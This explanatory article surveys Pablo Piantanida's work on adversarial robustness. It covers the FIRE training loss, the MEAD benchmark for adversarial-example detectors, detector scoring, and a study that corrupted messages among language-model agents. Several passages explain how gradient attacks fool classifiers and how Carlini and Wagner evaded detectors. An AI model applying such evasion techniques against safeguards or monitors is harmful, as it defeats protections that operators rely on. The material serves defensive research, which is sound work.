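# Pablo Piantanida's work on adversarial robustness and the detection of adversarial examples

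## Adversarial examples, the two kinds of defence, and how they are scored

Pablo Piantanida is an information theorist who studies the reliability of machine learning, including adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. He studied electrical engineering in Buenos Aires and took a doctorate at Université Paris-Sud in 2007. His own page, *Pablo Piantanida*, lists compression, security and privacy among his earlier subjects. He is now a full professor at CentraleSupélec, part of Université Paris-Saclay, and directs the International Laboratory on Learning Systems in Montreal, a joint venture of six institutions that McGill University (2022) announced in April of that year. His profile at Mila, the Quebec AI institute (*Pablo Piantanida*), lists AI safety among his research topics.

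Piantanida co-wrote all his papers on adversarial examples, and other people are their first authors. The first paper, *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization* (Picot, Messina and colleagues, June 2021), introduced FIRE, a training method that makes classifiers harder to fool. A year later, *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) proposed a stricter test for detectors of adversarial examples. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) gave a rule for combining several detectors. Two detectors built on a statistical notion of depth, HAMPER for images and LAROUSSE for text, also appeared in 2023. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (2024) again addressed how to combine detectors.

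Since then he has mostly worked on other topics. The recent publications that Mila lists deal with auditing language models, measuring uncertainty and making a classifier forget a class, and none presents a new detector of adversarial examples. He has returned to robustness in other forms. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) studied networks of language-model agents that pass answers to one another. It replaced the answers of chosen agents with biased ones and counted how many later decisions changed. Agents in a chain or a ring changed their decisions most often, and agents in densely connected networks did so less. The disturbance in that study is a message from another agent, so it can't be measured in pixels.

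### What counts as a small change

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a soft prediction, which is a probability for each class. The softmax function computes these probabilities from the network's raw outputs. The decision, f(x), is the class with the highest probability. In the notation of Picot and colleagues, an adversarial example is an input x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, for which f(x′) differs from the true class y. If the classifier was right about x, this means the perturbation δ changed the decision. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the perturbation, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use.

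The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, and the L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The meaning of ε depends heavily on which norm an experiment uses. For example, each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. A common L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers by that amount makes a change of about 1.7 in the L2 norm and about 96 in the L1 norm.

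Granese and colleagues tested detectors with L1 budgets from 5 to 40, L2 budgets from 0.125 to 2, and L∞ budgets from about 0.03 to 0.5. Changes at the top of the L∞ range are hardly slight, since a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture uniform grey. Another attack rotates or shifts the whole image a little, which changes many pixel values by a lot but leaves the picture recognisable to a person. The three norms are not much use as limits on that attack, so Granese and colleagues capped the angle and the shift instead.

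An attack with budget ε can succeed only if x lies within ε of a decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest probability. Some attackers also want a particular wrong answer. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows a photograph of a bagel that a classifier takes for a piano after an invisible change. An untargeted attack on this photograph succeeds if the classifier answers anything other than "bagel", while a targeted attack aimed at "piano" succeeds only if it answers "piano".

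### How attackers find adversarial examples

A white-box attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be the scores for all classes or only the predicted label. Li and colleagues also mention a grey-box setting, in which the attacker has the classifier but does not know the detector's design. The attacks that Granese and colleagues call white-box fit this grey-box setting, because they state that their attackers do not know the detection method. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, is a harder test.

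Finding the smallest perturbation that works is a difficult optimisation problem, so many attacks instead maximise the loss within the perturbation budget. This is the same loss that training minimises, usually −log q(y|x), where q(y|x) is the probability the classifier gives to the true class. The loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. To increase it, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, rather than with respect to the weights as in training.

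The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every pixel value by the same small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss: x′ = x + α · sgn(∇ₓℓ), with α no larger than ε. This takes very little compute, but it can miss adversarial examples that a search with more steps would find.

Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) repeats the same move in smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time. After each step, it projects the result back into the budget if needed. It usually starts from a random point near x, so that several runs can explore different directions.

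PGD became the usual test for defences, but Picot and colleagues note that it can overestimate a model's robustness, for instance when a badly chosen step size makes the attack fail. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, removes the need for hand tuning. It runs a fixed set of attacks, including two extensions of PGD and one that uses only the classifier's outputs, and an input counts as robust only if the classifier withstands them all.

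Plain PGD is enough to fool models without a defence. In *THUNDER*, a benchmark that Piantanida co-authored, Marza, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) ran it against 23 pathology foundation models for cancer research. These are large networks that turn small tiles of tissue images into features for a later classifier. With a budget of 0.0015, the average F1-score (a measure of classification quality, out of 100) fell by about 34 points for the most resistant model and by 69 or more for the most fragile. Robustness varied widely even among models that do comparably well on clean images. At a budget over twenty times larger, the altered tile was still indistinguishable from the original.

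### Two defences and what they cost

One answer is to make the classifier itself robust. The most popular way of doing so is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples made against it during training. Formally, the defender looks for weights θ that minimise the expected value of the worst loss within the budget:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x′, y) ]

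No one can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training approximates it with PGD. This takes a lot of computation because each batch of training images needs new adversarial examples, and PGD computes several gradients to make them before each weight update.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Piantanida (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Methods in Data Sciences*, the slides of a workshop talk, gives figures for the standard version of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The network took almost eleven hours to train. It correctly classified 87.1% of clean images (its natural accuracy) and 44.0% of images under AutoAttack (its robust accuracy), the latter measured at one budget and under one norm. Elsewhere in the slides, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 95% on clean images. The two networks may differ in more than their training,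 so the eight-point gap is only a rough guide to how much accuracy adversarial training loses.

The alternative is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector before or alongside it, a separate test that flags inputs as adversarial so that the operator can discard them. A detector can protect a model that its owner cannot retrain, and it does not change the classifier's answers on the inputs that pass. But discarding an attacked photograph of a road sign is less useful than reading the sign correctly, as a robust classifier does when it works. The detector also flags some clean inputs, and for each of these the operator either loses a good answer or needs a person to spend time checking the input.

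A more serious worry is that the attacker can also target the detector. In the FIRE paper, Picot and colleagues thought detection was useful against outliers but unsatisfactory against mild perturbations, and that sophisticated attacks could generally get around it. They had some reason to think so, since Carlini and Wagner, as Li and colleagues recount, got past ten detection methods in 2017. Picot, Messina and Piantanida, who all co-wrote the FIRE paper, were nevertheless publishing on detectors a year later. Their tests in MEAD do not address this worry, because the attackers in them ignore the detector.

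A supervised detector trains on both clean data and examples of attacks. NSS, for instance, computes statistics that natural photographs tend to share and learns how adversarial perturbations disturb them. LID estimates how many dimensions the data occupy locally in the outputs of the network's hidden layers, and learns how attacks change that estimate. An unsupervised detector trains on clean data only. MagNet learns to reconstruct normal inputs and flags those it reconstructs poorly, while feature squeezing compares the classifier's predictions for an input and for a simplified copy of it. The supervised approach uses more information, but the designer must guess in advance which attacks will come, and a detector trained on PGD may be of little use against other attacks. Unsupervised detectors don't require that guess, but they have trouble with attacks whose results look like ordinary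 data.

### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each input a score for how suspicious it is and flag everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean inputs. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Plotting the TPR against the FPR at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under that curve is the AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%.

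A detector in use runs at one threshold at a time, so papers also report the false-positive rate (FPR) at a fixed detection rate, typically 95%. Suppose a detector has an FPR of 30% at that setting and receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. It catches 95 of the attacks but also flags 2,970 of the 9,900 clean inputs, so only about one in 32 of its 3,065 alarms is a real attack. Even with an FPR of 1%, there would be 99 false alarms to 95 true ones. AUROC and FPR don't reflect this problem because neither depends on how common attacks are.

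The 30% in the example is realistic. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits and one of the easiest image benchmarks, the two best detectors that Granese and colleagues tested, NSS and MagNet, had average false-positive rates of 29.3% and 29.8%. On CIFAR-10 the lowest average was 66.1%, which would mean more than 6,500 false alarms in the same stream of 10,000 inputs.

AUROC can make such detectors look better than they are. Against the attack that rotates and shifts MNIST digits, NSS and MagNet had nearly the same AUROC, 87.1% and 86.9%. But at 95% detection, NSS flagged 57.8% of the clean digits and MagNet flagged 74.3%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would choose, while these two detectors differ mostly at the high detection rates an operator needs.

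### Errors, strangers and attacks

The January 2022 talk covers robustness and two related problems. One is misclassification, where the classifier is wrong about an ordinary input. The other is out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, as when a classifier of animals receives a picture of a car. In all three cases, Piantanida presents a method that treats the soft prediction as a probability distribution whose shape can be measured.

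Doctor, a method by Granese and colleagues, detects misclassification. It computes 1 − Σ q(y|x)², the chance that two labels drawn at random from the soft prediction would differ. With two classes, this is 0.18 when the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 0.5 when they are equal, so a high value suggests that the classifier is unsure and may be wrong. Doctor's advantage over simply using the highest probability depends on whether it can adjust the input slightly before scoring it. Using only the network's output, Doctor rejected 17.9% of the correct CIFAR-10 decisions when it caught 95% of the errors, compared with 18.2% for the simpler method. Adjusting the input as well reduced Doctor's figure to 13.9%.

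Igeood, the method for out-of-distribution inputs, measures how far a soft prediction lies from the typical soft prediction of each class. It uses the Fisher-Rao distance, which is the length of the shortest path between two probability distributions when length is measured with Fisher information. FIRE uses the same distance during training to compare the soft prediction for a clean image with the one for its attacked copy. The slides list new detectors of adversarial examples as a possible next use of that framework, and MEAD appeared five months later.

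## Training robust classifiers with the Fisher-Rao distance

FIRE is a form of adversarial training with a different loss. In the standard version, which Madry and colleagues published in 2018, the loss is −log q(y|x′), the cross-entropy at the attacked input x′. PGD finds only an approximate maximum of this loss, so the training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, as Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). Standard adversarial training therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, and researchers can only measure the classifier's robustness by trying known attacks on it. The training is also slow. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

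This loss has no separate term for clean images, and no setting that trades clean accuracy against robustness. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, has both. For each training image it minimises

−log q(y|x) + λ · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL(q(·|x) ‖ q(·|x′))

The clean loss, −log q(y|x), is low when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability on the unaltered image. The penalty is the KL divergence between the soft predictions for the clean and the attacked image, KL(q ‖ q′) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/q′(y)). Zhang and colleagues recommended setting λ, the weight on the penalty, to 6 for CIFAR-10, and *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still uses that value when it runs TRADES for comparison.

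FIRE keeps the clean loss and replaces the KL divergence with the squared Fisher-Rao distance d:

−log q(y|x) + λ · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of d²(q(·|x), q(·|x′))

In a training step on CIFAR-10, the network first computes its soft predictions for a batch of clean images. PGD then takes ten steps, each moving every pixel value by 0.007 in the direction that increases d, and keeps the total change within 0.031 (about 8/255). The optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the sum of the clean loss and the penalty.

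Only the clean loss uses the true label. The penalty favours predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they are right, so too large a λ is harmful. Picot and colleagues illustrate this with a logistic regression on two input variables. A moderate λ makes the predicted probability change more gradually with the input. With a very high λ, the probability hardly depends on the input, so the model is stable but useless.

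### How the distance works

Fisher information measures how quickly a probability distribution changes when its parameters change. FIRE holds the network's weights fixed and treats the input x as the parameter. A small step dx has squared length dxᵀG(x)dx, where G(x) is the Fisher information matrix. This matrix is the expected value of ∇ₓ log q(Y|x) ∇ₓ log q(Y|x)ᵀ when Y is a label drawn from the soft prediction. The length is zero if the step leaves the prediction unchanged, and it increases with how sharply the prediction changes.

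A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, but a prediction over ten classes has only nine degrees of freedom, because the probabilities must sum to one. Many different pixel changes therefore have length zero, and the matrix G(x) is singular. To get around this, Picot and colleagues leave pixel space and give each distribution one coordinate per class:

z_y = 2√q(y)

The squares of these coordinates sum to 4, so every distribution is a point on a sphere of radius 2, in the part where no coordinate is negative. Since q(y) = z_y²/4, the derivative of log q(y) with respect to z_y is 2/z_y. Its expected square is (z_y²/4) · (4/z_y²) = 1, and the cross terms vanish because log q(y) depends on no other coordinate. The Fisher information matrix is then the identity matrix, which means that Fisher length on this sphere is ordinary length. The shortest path between two points on a sphere is an arc of a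 great circle, and its length is the radius times the angle between the points:

d(q, q′) = 2 arccos( Σ √(q(y) q′(y)) )

Because the coordinates are never negative, the angle is at most π/2, so d is at most 2 · π/2 = π. It reaches π only when no class has positive probability in both predictions. The formula gives the length of the shortest path through all possible distributions over the classes. A particular network may not be able to produce every distribution on that path, and then the shortest path through its own predictions would be longer.

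With two classes, the formula also shows that the distance is most sensitive near the decision boundary. Let h be the difference between the network's two raw scores, so that the boundary is at h = 0. Raising h from 0 to 1 moves the prediction a Fisher-Rao distance of 0.48, while raising it from 5 to 6 moves the prediction only 0.06. The distance is never more than half the change in h.

### Fisher-Rao distance against KL divergence

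The two penalties are nearly the same for small changes, since KL(q ‖ q′) = d²/2 plus terms of order d³, and both are zero exactly when q′ = q. They differ for large changes. Suppose a classifier gives two classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) on a clean image, and an attack changes them. The last two columns of the table apply the weights from Picot and colleagues' main experiments, 12 for FIRE and 6 for TRADES.

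| Prediction after the attack | d | KL | FIRE penalty, 12d² | TRADES penalty, 6KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.88, 0.12) | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.93 | 0.37 | 10.3 | 2.2 |
| (0.001, 0.999) | 2.43 | 5.89 | 71.1 | 35.4 |
| (0.000001, 0.999999) | 2.50 | 12.1 | 74.8 | 72.7 |

The KL divergence doubles between the last two rows, although the classifier is certain of the wrong class in both. It grows without limit as the probability of the originally favoured class approaches zero. The Fisher-Rao distance hardly changes, because no prediction can be much further than 2.50 from (0.9, 0.1). A few images on which the classifier fails completely can therefore dominate a batch more easily in TRADES than in FIRE.

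For small changes, TRADES's weight of 6 on the KL divergence corresponds to a weight of 3 on d², so FIRE with λ = 12 penalizes these changes four times as heavily. Picot and colleagues chose 12 because it gave FIRE about the same natural accuracy as TRADES on CIFAR-10. This is a reasonable way to match the two methods, but it means the experiments compare a strong, bounded penalty with a weaker, unbounded one.

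Using the squared Hellinger distance, 2 − 2Σ√(q(y)q′(y)), as the penalty partly tests whether FIRE's gain comes from having a bounded penalty. This distance increases with the Fisher-Rao distance d and never exceeds 2. On CIFAR-10, it gave 85.96% natural and 50.52% robust accuracy, compared with 85.84% and 50.47% for the KL divergence and 85.98% and 51.45% for FIRE. A bounded penalty is apparently not enough to produce FIRE's gain, though the Hellinger result would also depend on the penalty's weight.

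### The Gaussian model

Picot and colleagues also compared the losses on a problem simple enough to show every possible classifier. Two equally common classes have Gaussian inputs with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, and the classifier decides by the sign of θᵀx. The natural error P and the robust error P′ then have exact formulas:

P = Φ( −θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ) ) and P′ = Φ( (ε‖θ‖₂ − θᵀμ) / √(θᵀΣθ) )

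Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Only the direction of θ matters, so in two dimensions one angle specifies each classifier, and all achievable pairs of accuracies lie on one curve. Some points on this curve are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other classifier improves one accuracy without lowering the other.

For one choice of μ, Σ and ε, they minimised both losses at many values of λ and marked the results on the curve. FIRE's solutions covered all the Pareto-optimal points. TRADES's solutions covered most but missed a segment that included the point with the best average of the two accuracies. The Hellinger penalty's solutions covered about half.

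In their introduction, Picot and colleagues cite their Proposition 2 as proof that FIRE can reach every Pareto-optimal point in this model while other methods fail, but the proposition bounds P′ in terms of P, ε and the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Σ. This bound holds for every θ, whichever loss produced it, so it can't distinguish FIRE from TRADES. The difference between them is a numerical observation on a single two-dimensional example, and the paper's conclusion leaves its theoretical explanation to future work.

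The example is also unusual because the attack budget of 0.1 is about twice the distance from the centre of either class to the midpoint between them, so the attacker can push a typical input well past any boundary. The classifier that is most accurate on clean inputs gets 78.4% of them right, but only 18.3% under attack. The most robust classifier gets 60.8% right on clean inputs and 30.9% under attack. A classifier that always gave the same answer would get 50% right under attack, which is better than either.

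### Results on images

The main experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. To test the penalty directly, Picot and colleagues trained classifiers with TRADES and FIRE five times each, using the same network and training settings, and attacked them with AutoAttack. The L∞ budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets.

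| Data | Method | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | TRADES | 99.27% | 94.27% | 2h22 |
| MNIST | FIRE | 99.22% | 94.44% | 2h06 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 85.84% | 50.47% | 13h49 |
| CIFAR-10 | FIRE | 85.98% | 51.45% | 11h00 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 59.62% | 25.89% | 13h49 |
| CIFAR-100 | FIRE | 61.03% | 26.42% | 11h10 |

On MNIST, the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, FIRE's gain of 0.98 points in robust accuracy is about three times the standard deviation of either method. On CIFAR-100, the clearer gain is in natural accuracy, at 1.41 points. The largest gain in robust accuracy here is about half the improvement of up to roughly 2% over the KL penalty stated in the paper's introduction.

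Picot and colleagues presume that FIRE trains faster because its loss takes five operations to compute and the KL divergence takes six. This is hard to believe, since a few operations on ten probabilities take almost no time compared with repeatedly running the images through a large network. They timed each method with its own official code, so differences between the programs seem a more likely cause. The Hellinger version took 11h02 on CIFAR-10, nearly the same as FIRE.

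FIRE's lead is smaller against TRADES in its official configuration, which reaches 84.79% natural accuracy and 52.12% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Plain FIRE has lower robust accuracy but a higher average of the two, 68.72% to 68.45%, a 0.27-point lead that is about as large as the run-to-run variation. A method by Rice and colleagues that stops adversarial training before it overfits came within 0.04 points of FIRE's average, but it took 42 hours. When Picot and colleagues combined FIRE with self-adaptive training, which softens the training labels, robust accuracy rose to 53.26% and natural accuracy fell to 83.70%.

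Each of these results is one point on a method's trade-off curve. Varying λ gives a better comparison, and Picot and colleagues did this for a smaller network on CIFAR-10, with values from 0 to 50 and two runs per setting. FIRE and TRADES performed alike below 80% natural accuracy. Above that, FIRE had up to one percentage point more natural accuracy at the same robust accuracy. TRADES reached the highest robust accuracy, 44.21%, with 78.69% natural accuracy, while FIRE's highest was 43.57%, with 81.23% natural accuracy. The evidence therefore supports a modest improvement in the trade-off, in the range most users would want, but not a higher maximum robust accuracy.

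More data made a much bigger difference than the change of penalty. With 500,000 additional photographs, a different network and longer training, FIRE reached 89.73% natural accuracy and 59.97% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was over eight points lower without these changes. The method that Carmon and colleagues introduced with those photographs reached 59.69% robust accuracy.

### Fisher information in later work

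Later researchers have used the same geometry for other purposes. *FRInGe* (2026) explains a classifier's decisions by following the great-circle path between two predictions, and *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) scores a model's robustness by the size of its Fisher information matrix over a data set. The "Fisher-Rao norm" in Yin and Ruan's *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization* (2024) measures the complexity of a network, not the distance between two predictions.

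The recent method closest to FIRE is in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They object that an attack can raise the loss without changing the predicted class. They start from the approximation KL ≈ ½ δᵀF(x)δ, where F(x) is the Fisher information matrix in pixel space, called G(x) in FIRE's derivation. Under this approximation, the small perturbation of a given L2 size that changes the prediction most lies along the eigenvector of F(x) with the largest eigenvalue. For CIFAR-10, they compute that eigenvector from a 10 × 10 matrix instead of a 3,072 × 3,072 one, move the image along the signs of the eigenvector's entries, and train on the result with ordinary cross-entropy. They use Fisher information to make the attack and, unlike FIRE, do not penalize the distance between predictions.

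One weakness is that ½ δᵀF(x)δ has the same value for δ and −δ, so the eigenvector alone does not show which one lowers the probability of the true class. The published algorithm has no step that chooses between them. Wei and colleagues report better robustness than existing methods, but they ran AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5, so their scores are not comparable with FIRE's.

### Robust image classification today

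FIRE's scores are now well below the best published results. On RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this kind of test, the best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has 73.71% robust and 93.68% natural accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues published it in 2024, and it still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). FIRE is not on the leaderboard, but its 51.45% without extra data would rank around 72nd. On CIFAR-100, where FIRE had 26.42%, the best figure is now 42.66%.

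The MeanSparse model appears to be ahead, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names it the most robust. It is the record model with an added operation that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. Another attack, which computes gradients in a way that works around this operation, lowers MeanSparse's accuracy to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it second.

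Most of the progress came from synthetic training images and larger networks. Carmon and colleagues' model, trained with 500,000 extra photographs, scores 59.53% on RobustBench. A network of the same design trained on 20 million images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, scores 67.31%. A larger network trained on 50 million such images scores 70.69%. The record model is larger still and was trained on 300 million. It uses the TRADES loss, with a weight of 5 on the KL divergence.

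Better losses have still helped, though less when data are plentiful. An improved KL penalty from 2024 reaches 57.09% without extra data, against 53.08% for the original TRADES model with the same network design, although the rest of the training recipe may also have improved in those five years. With 20 million synthetic images, the improved penalty gives 67.73%, only 0.42 points above the 67.31% model. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses the internal representations of diffusion models as an extra training signal, and finds gains in both clean and robust accuracy on top of those from synthetic images.

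Robust models are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary classifiers. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, for perturbations of up to 8/255, with ordinary classifiers. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary classifier (99.5%) and 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar design. Even the ten most robust models were on average 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier.

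Scale alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap in robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on synthetic data of varying amount and quality, and fitted curves that predict robust accuracy from these factors. The curves level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with over 10²¹ to train the record model. They estimate that 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 would need roughly 3,000 years to do this. In a small study, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. The attack had changed roughly one image in ten so much that its original label no longer fitted, so some of the error the benchmark measures comes from wrong labels.

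## Testing detectors against several attacks at once, and combining detectors in response

Picot and colleagues cited one source, Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), for their view that attackers can get around detectors. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven recent papers and defeated all of them. They considered three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector, a perfect-knowledge attacker knows its design and parameters, and a limited-knowledge attacker knows only its design and training method. The limited-knowledge attacker must build a substitute detector, attack that, and hope the result also fools the real one.

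Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than people had believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker. Against the attacker with perfect knowledge, five gave no added robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data sets.

One of the ten, by Gong and colleagues, was a second neural network trained to tell clean images from adversarial ones. On MNIST it was 98% accurate against an attacker who did not try to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then merged the classifier and the detector into a single function with an eleventh class, "adversarial", which the function outputs whenever the detector flags an image. Any attack that makes this function output a wrong digit has fooled both networks. Their attack succeeded every time, and the average L2 change it needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. They also found that the most obvious loss function for such an attack often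 makes a detector look far more robust than it is.

MEAD addresses a different weakness in how researchers tested detectors. They usually assumed a single attack, which the detector's designer implicitly knew in advance.

### How MEAD scores a detector

MEAD attacks each test image several times under the same norm and budget. It varies the algorithm and also the objective, the quantity that the attacker tries to maximise. Let q be the soft prediction for the clean image and q′ the one for the attacked image. The four objectives are:

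- Cross-entropy, −log q′(y), which lowers the probability of the true class.
- KL divergence, KL(q ‖ q′), which moves the prediction away from the clean one.
- Fisher-Rao distance between q and q′, which does the same with FIRE's measure.
- Gini impurity, 1 − √(Σ q′(y)²), which makes the classifier as unsure as possible.

Gini impurity is nearly the quantity that Doctor uses to find misclassified inputs. An attack that maximises Gini impurity tends to stop near the decision boundary, while a cross-entropy attack continues into another class's region.

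For each L1 budget, MEAD runs PGD with each of the four objectives, giving four attacks per image. For each L∞ budget, it runs PGD, FGSM and BIM (PGD without the random start) with each objective, giving twelve. Two of the six L∞ budgets include a thirteenth attack. On CIFAR-10, one of these two additional attacks is Square Attack, a random search that uses only the classifier's outputs.

MEAD then discards every attempt that fails to fool the classifier and passes the rest to the detector. The detector succeeds on an attacked image only if it flags all the remaining attempts. Clean images count individually, as usual. In effect, each attacked image receives the score of its least suspicious successful attack, and the AUROC measures how well these scores separate attacked images from clean ones.

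### Why the objective matters

Granese and colleagues used artificial data to illustrate how an attack's objective affects detection. They drew 300 points around each of two centres in the plane, trained a small classifier to separate them, and attacked it with PGD. A simple detector trained on Gini attacks was 87% accurate on new Gini attacks but only 63% accurate on cross-entropy attacks. One trained on cross-entropy attacks was 71% accurate on new cross-entropy attacks and 62% accurate on Gini attacks. A detector trained on both was 79.8% accurate on Gini attacks and 66.3% accurate on cross-entropy attacks.

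The perturbation budget changed in this test along with the objective. Granese and colleagues set it to 1.2 for cross-entropy and 5 for Gini impurity so that each attack would cut the classifier's accuracy to 50%. Some of the fall in detection performance could therefore come from the size of the perturbations.

Their results on CIFAR-10 are better evidence because the algorithm and budget stay fixed. Under PGD with an L1 budget of 40, feature squeezing had a false-positive rate of 4.8% at 95% detection when the attacks maximised KL divergence, and 68.1% when they maximised Gini impurity. LID had the opposite weakness, with 54.7% for KL attacks and 32.6% for Gini attacks. Testing with only one objective would therefore have given the wrong ranking of these two detectors for the other. Granese and colleagues think unsupervised detectors struggle with Gini attacks because inputs near the decision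 boundary are easy to mistake for clean ones.

### Results for five detectors

The main experiments tested NSS, LID, feature squeezing, MagNet and KD-BU. KD-BU estimates the density of the data around an input in the last hidden layer and the network's uncertainty about that input. The three supervised detectors were trained only on PGD attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.03125 (about 8/255). Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the false-positive rate at 95% detection.

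| Detector | Type | MNIST, average | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, L∞ budget 0.03125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | supervised | 90.7% / 29.3% | 71.8% / 66.1% | 83.0% / 55.3% |
| LID | supervised | 85.4% / 41.1% | 64.0% / 81.8% | 41.4% / 96.5% |
| KD-BU | supervised | 51.5% / 93.9% | 53.0% / 95.2% | 29.2% / 97.3% |
| Feature squeezing | unsupervised | 72.8% / 71.3% | 66.4% / 73.6% | 59.6% / 79.0% |
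| MagNet | unsupervised | 93.4% / 29.8% | 64.6% / 69.7% | 58.6% / 82.0% |

None of these detectors would be usable on CIFAR-10. MagNet, the best on MNIST, scores almost 29 AUROC points lower on CIFAR-10's harder images, which supports Carlini and Wagner's warning against testing on MNIST alone. LID and KD-BU do worse than chance in the last column, even though they were trained on PGD attacks of exactly that size.

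The ranking on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on one attack. The averages give equal weight to four groups: L1, L2, L∞, and a group containing only the attack that rotates and shifts the image. That attack therefore counts for a quarter of the average, and NSS does well on it, with an AUROC of 88.5%. When only the three norm groups are averaged, feature squeezing comes first with 67.7%, ahead of NSS with 66.3%.

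The averages also include L∞ budgets as large as 0.5, and large changes are generally easier to detect. MagNet's AUROC rises from 58.6% at the smallest L∞ budget to 98.0% at the largest, so attacks that a person could also spot considerably raise its L∞ average of 78.0%.

### How much of the drop comes from the scoring rule

A detector will usually score lower when it has to catch every attack on an image, even if no single attack is hard for it. Suppose it catches each attack 90% of the time, independently of the others. It then catches all of four attacks 66% of the time, and all of thirteen 25% of the time. These figures overstate the effect somewhat, because MEAD discards failed attacks. On CIFAR-10, an average of 2.8 of the four PGD attacks succeed at an L1 budget of 40, and the detector would catch all of those about 74% of the time. At an L∞ budget of 0.125, an average of 9 of the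 thirteen attacks succeed, and it would catch all of those about 39% of the time.

In practice the attacks are not independent, and how much the images they get past a detector overlap depends on the detector. On CIFAR-10, MagNet's AUROC under MEAD is at most 2.2 points below its worst result for a single objective, so it mostly misses the same images whatever the objective. By contrast, LID's AUROC at an L1 budget of 40 is at least 83.8% for each objective separately but 54.9% for all four together. Much of LID's failure under MEAD therefore comes from missing different images under different objectives, which a test with one objective would not reveal.

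A detector can also score higher under MEAD than against one of MEAD's component attacks alone. Feature squeezing averages 73.5% against L1 attacks with Gini impurity alone and 75.4% under MEAD, because the two scores cover different images. If the Gini attack on an image fails but the cross-entropy attack succeeds, the image is excluded from the Gini test but stays in MEAD, where feature squeezing may detect it easily. The gap between a MEAD score and a single-attack score therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much adding attacks hurts a detector.

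The all-or-nothing rule is fair when an attacker can submit many versions of an image and loses nothing if the detector rejects some of them. It is less fair when the operator blocks a user after the first alarm, because every extra attempt then adds to the attacker's risk.

Granese and colleagues left the case of attackers who know the detector to future work, but at least two of their five detectors had already failed against stronger attacks. Carlini and Wagner broke MagNet in a second paper in 2017. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), Sharma and Chen broke feature squeezing in 2018.

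### A minimax mixture of detectors

If detectors have different weaknesses, combining them might help. Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024), in *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, derived a rule for combining them. Their defender cannot retrain the classifier and has no data, only a set of ready-made detectors. They assume that at least one detector is effective against each attack in use, but the defender doesn't know which attack is coming.

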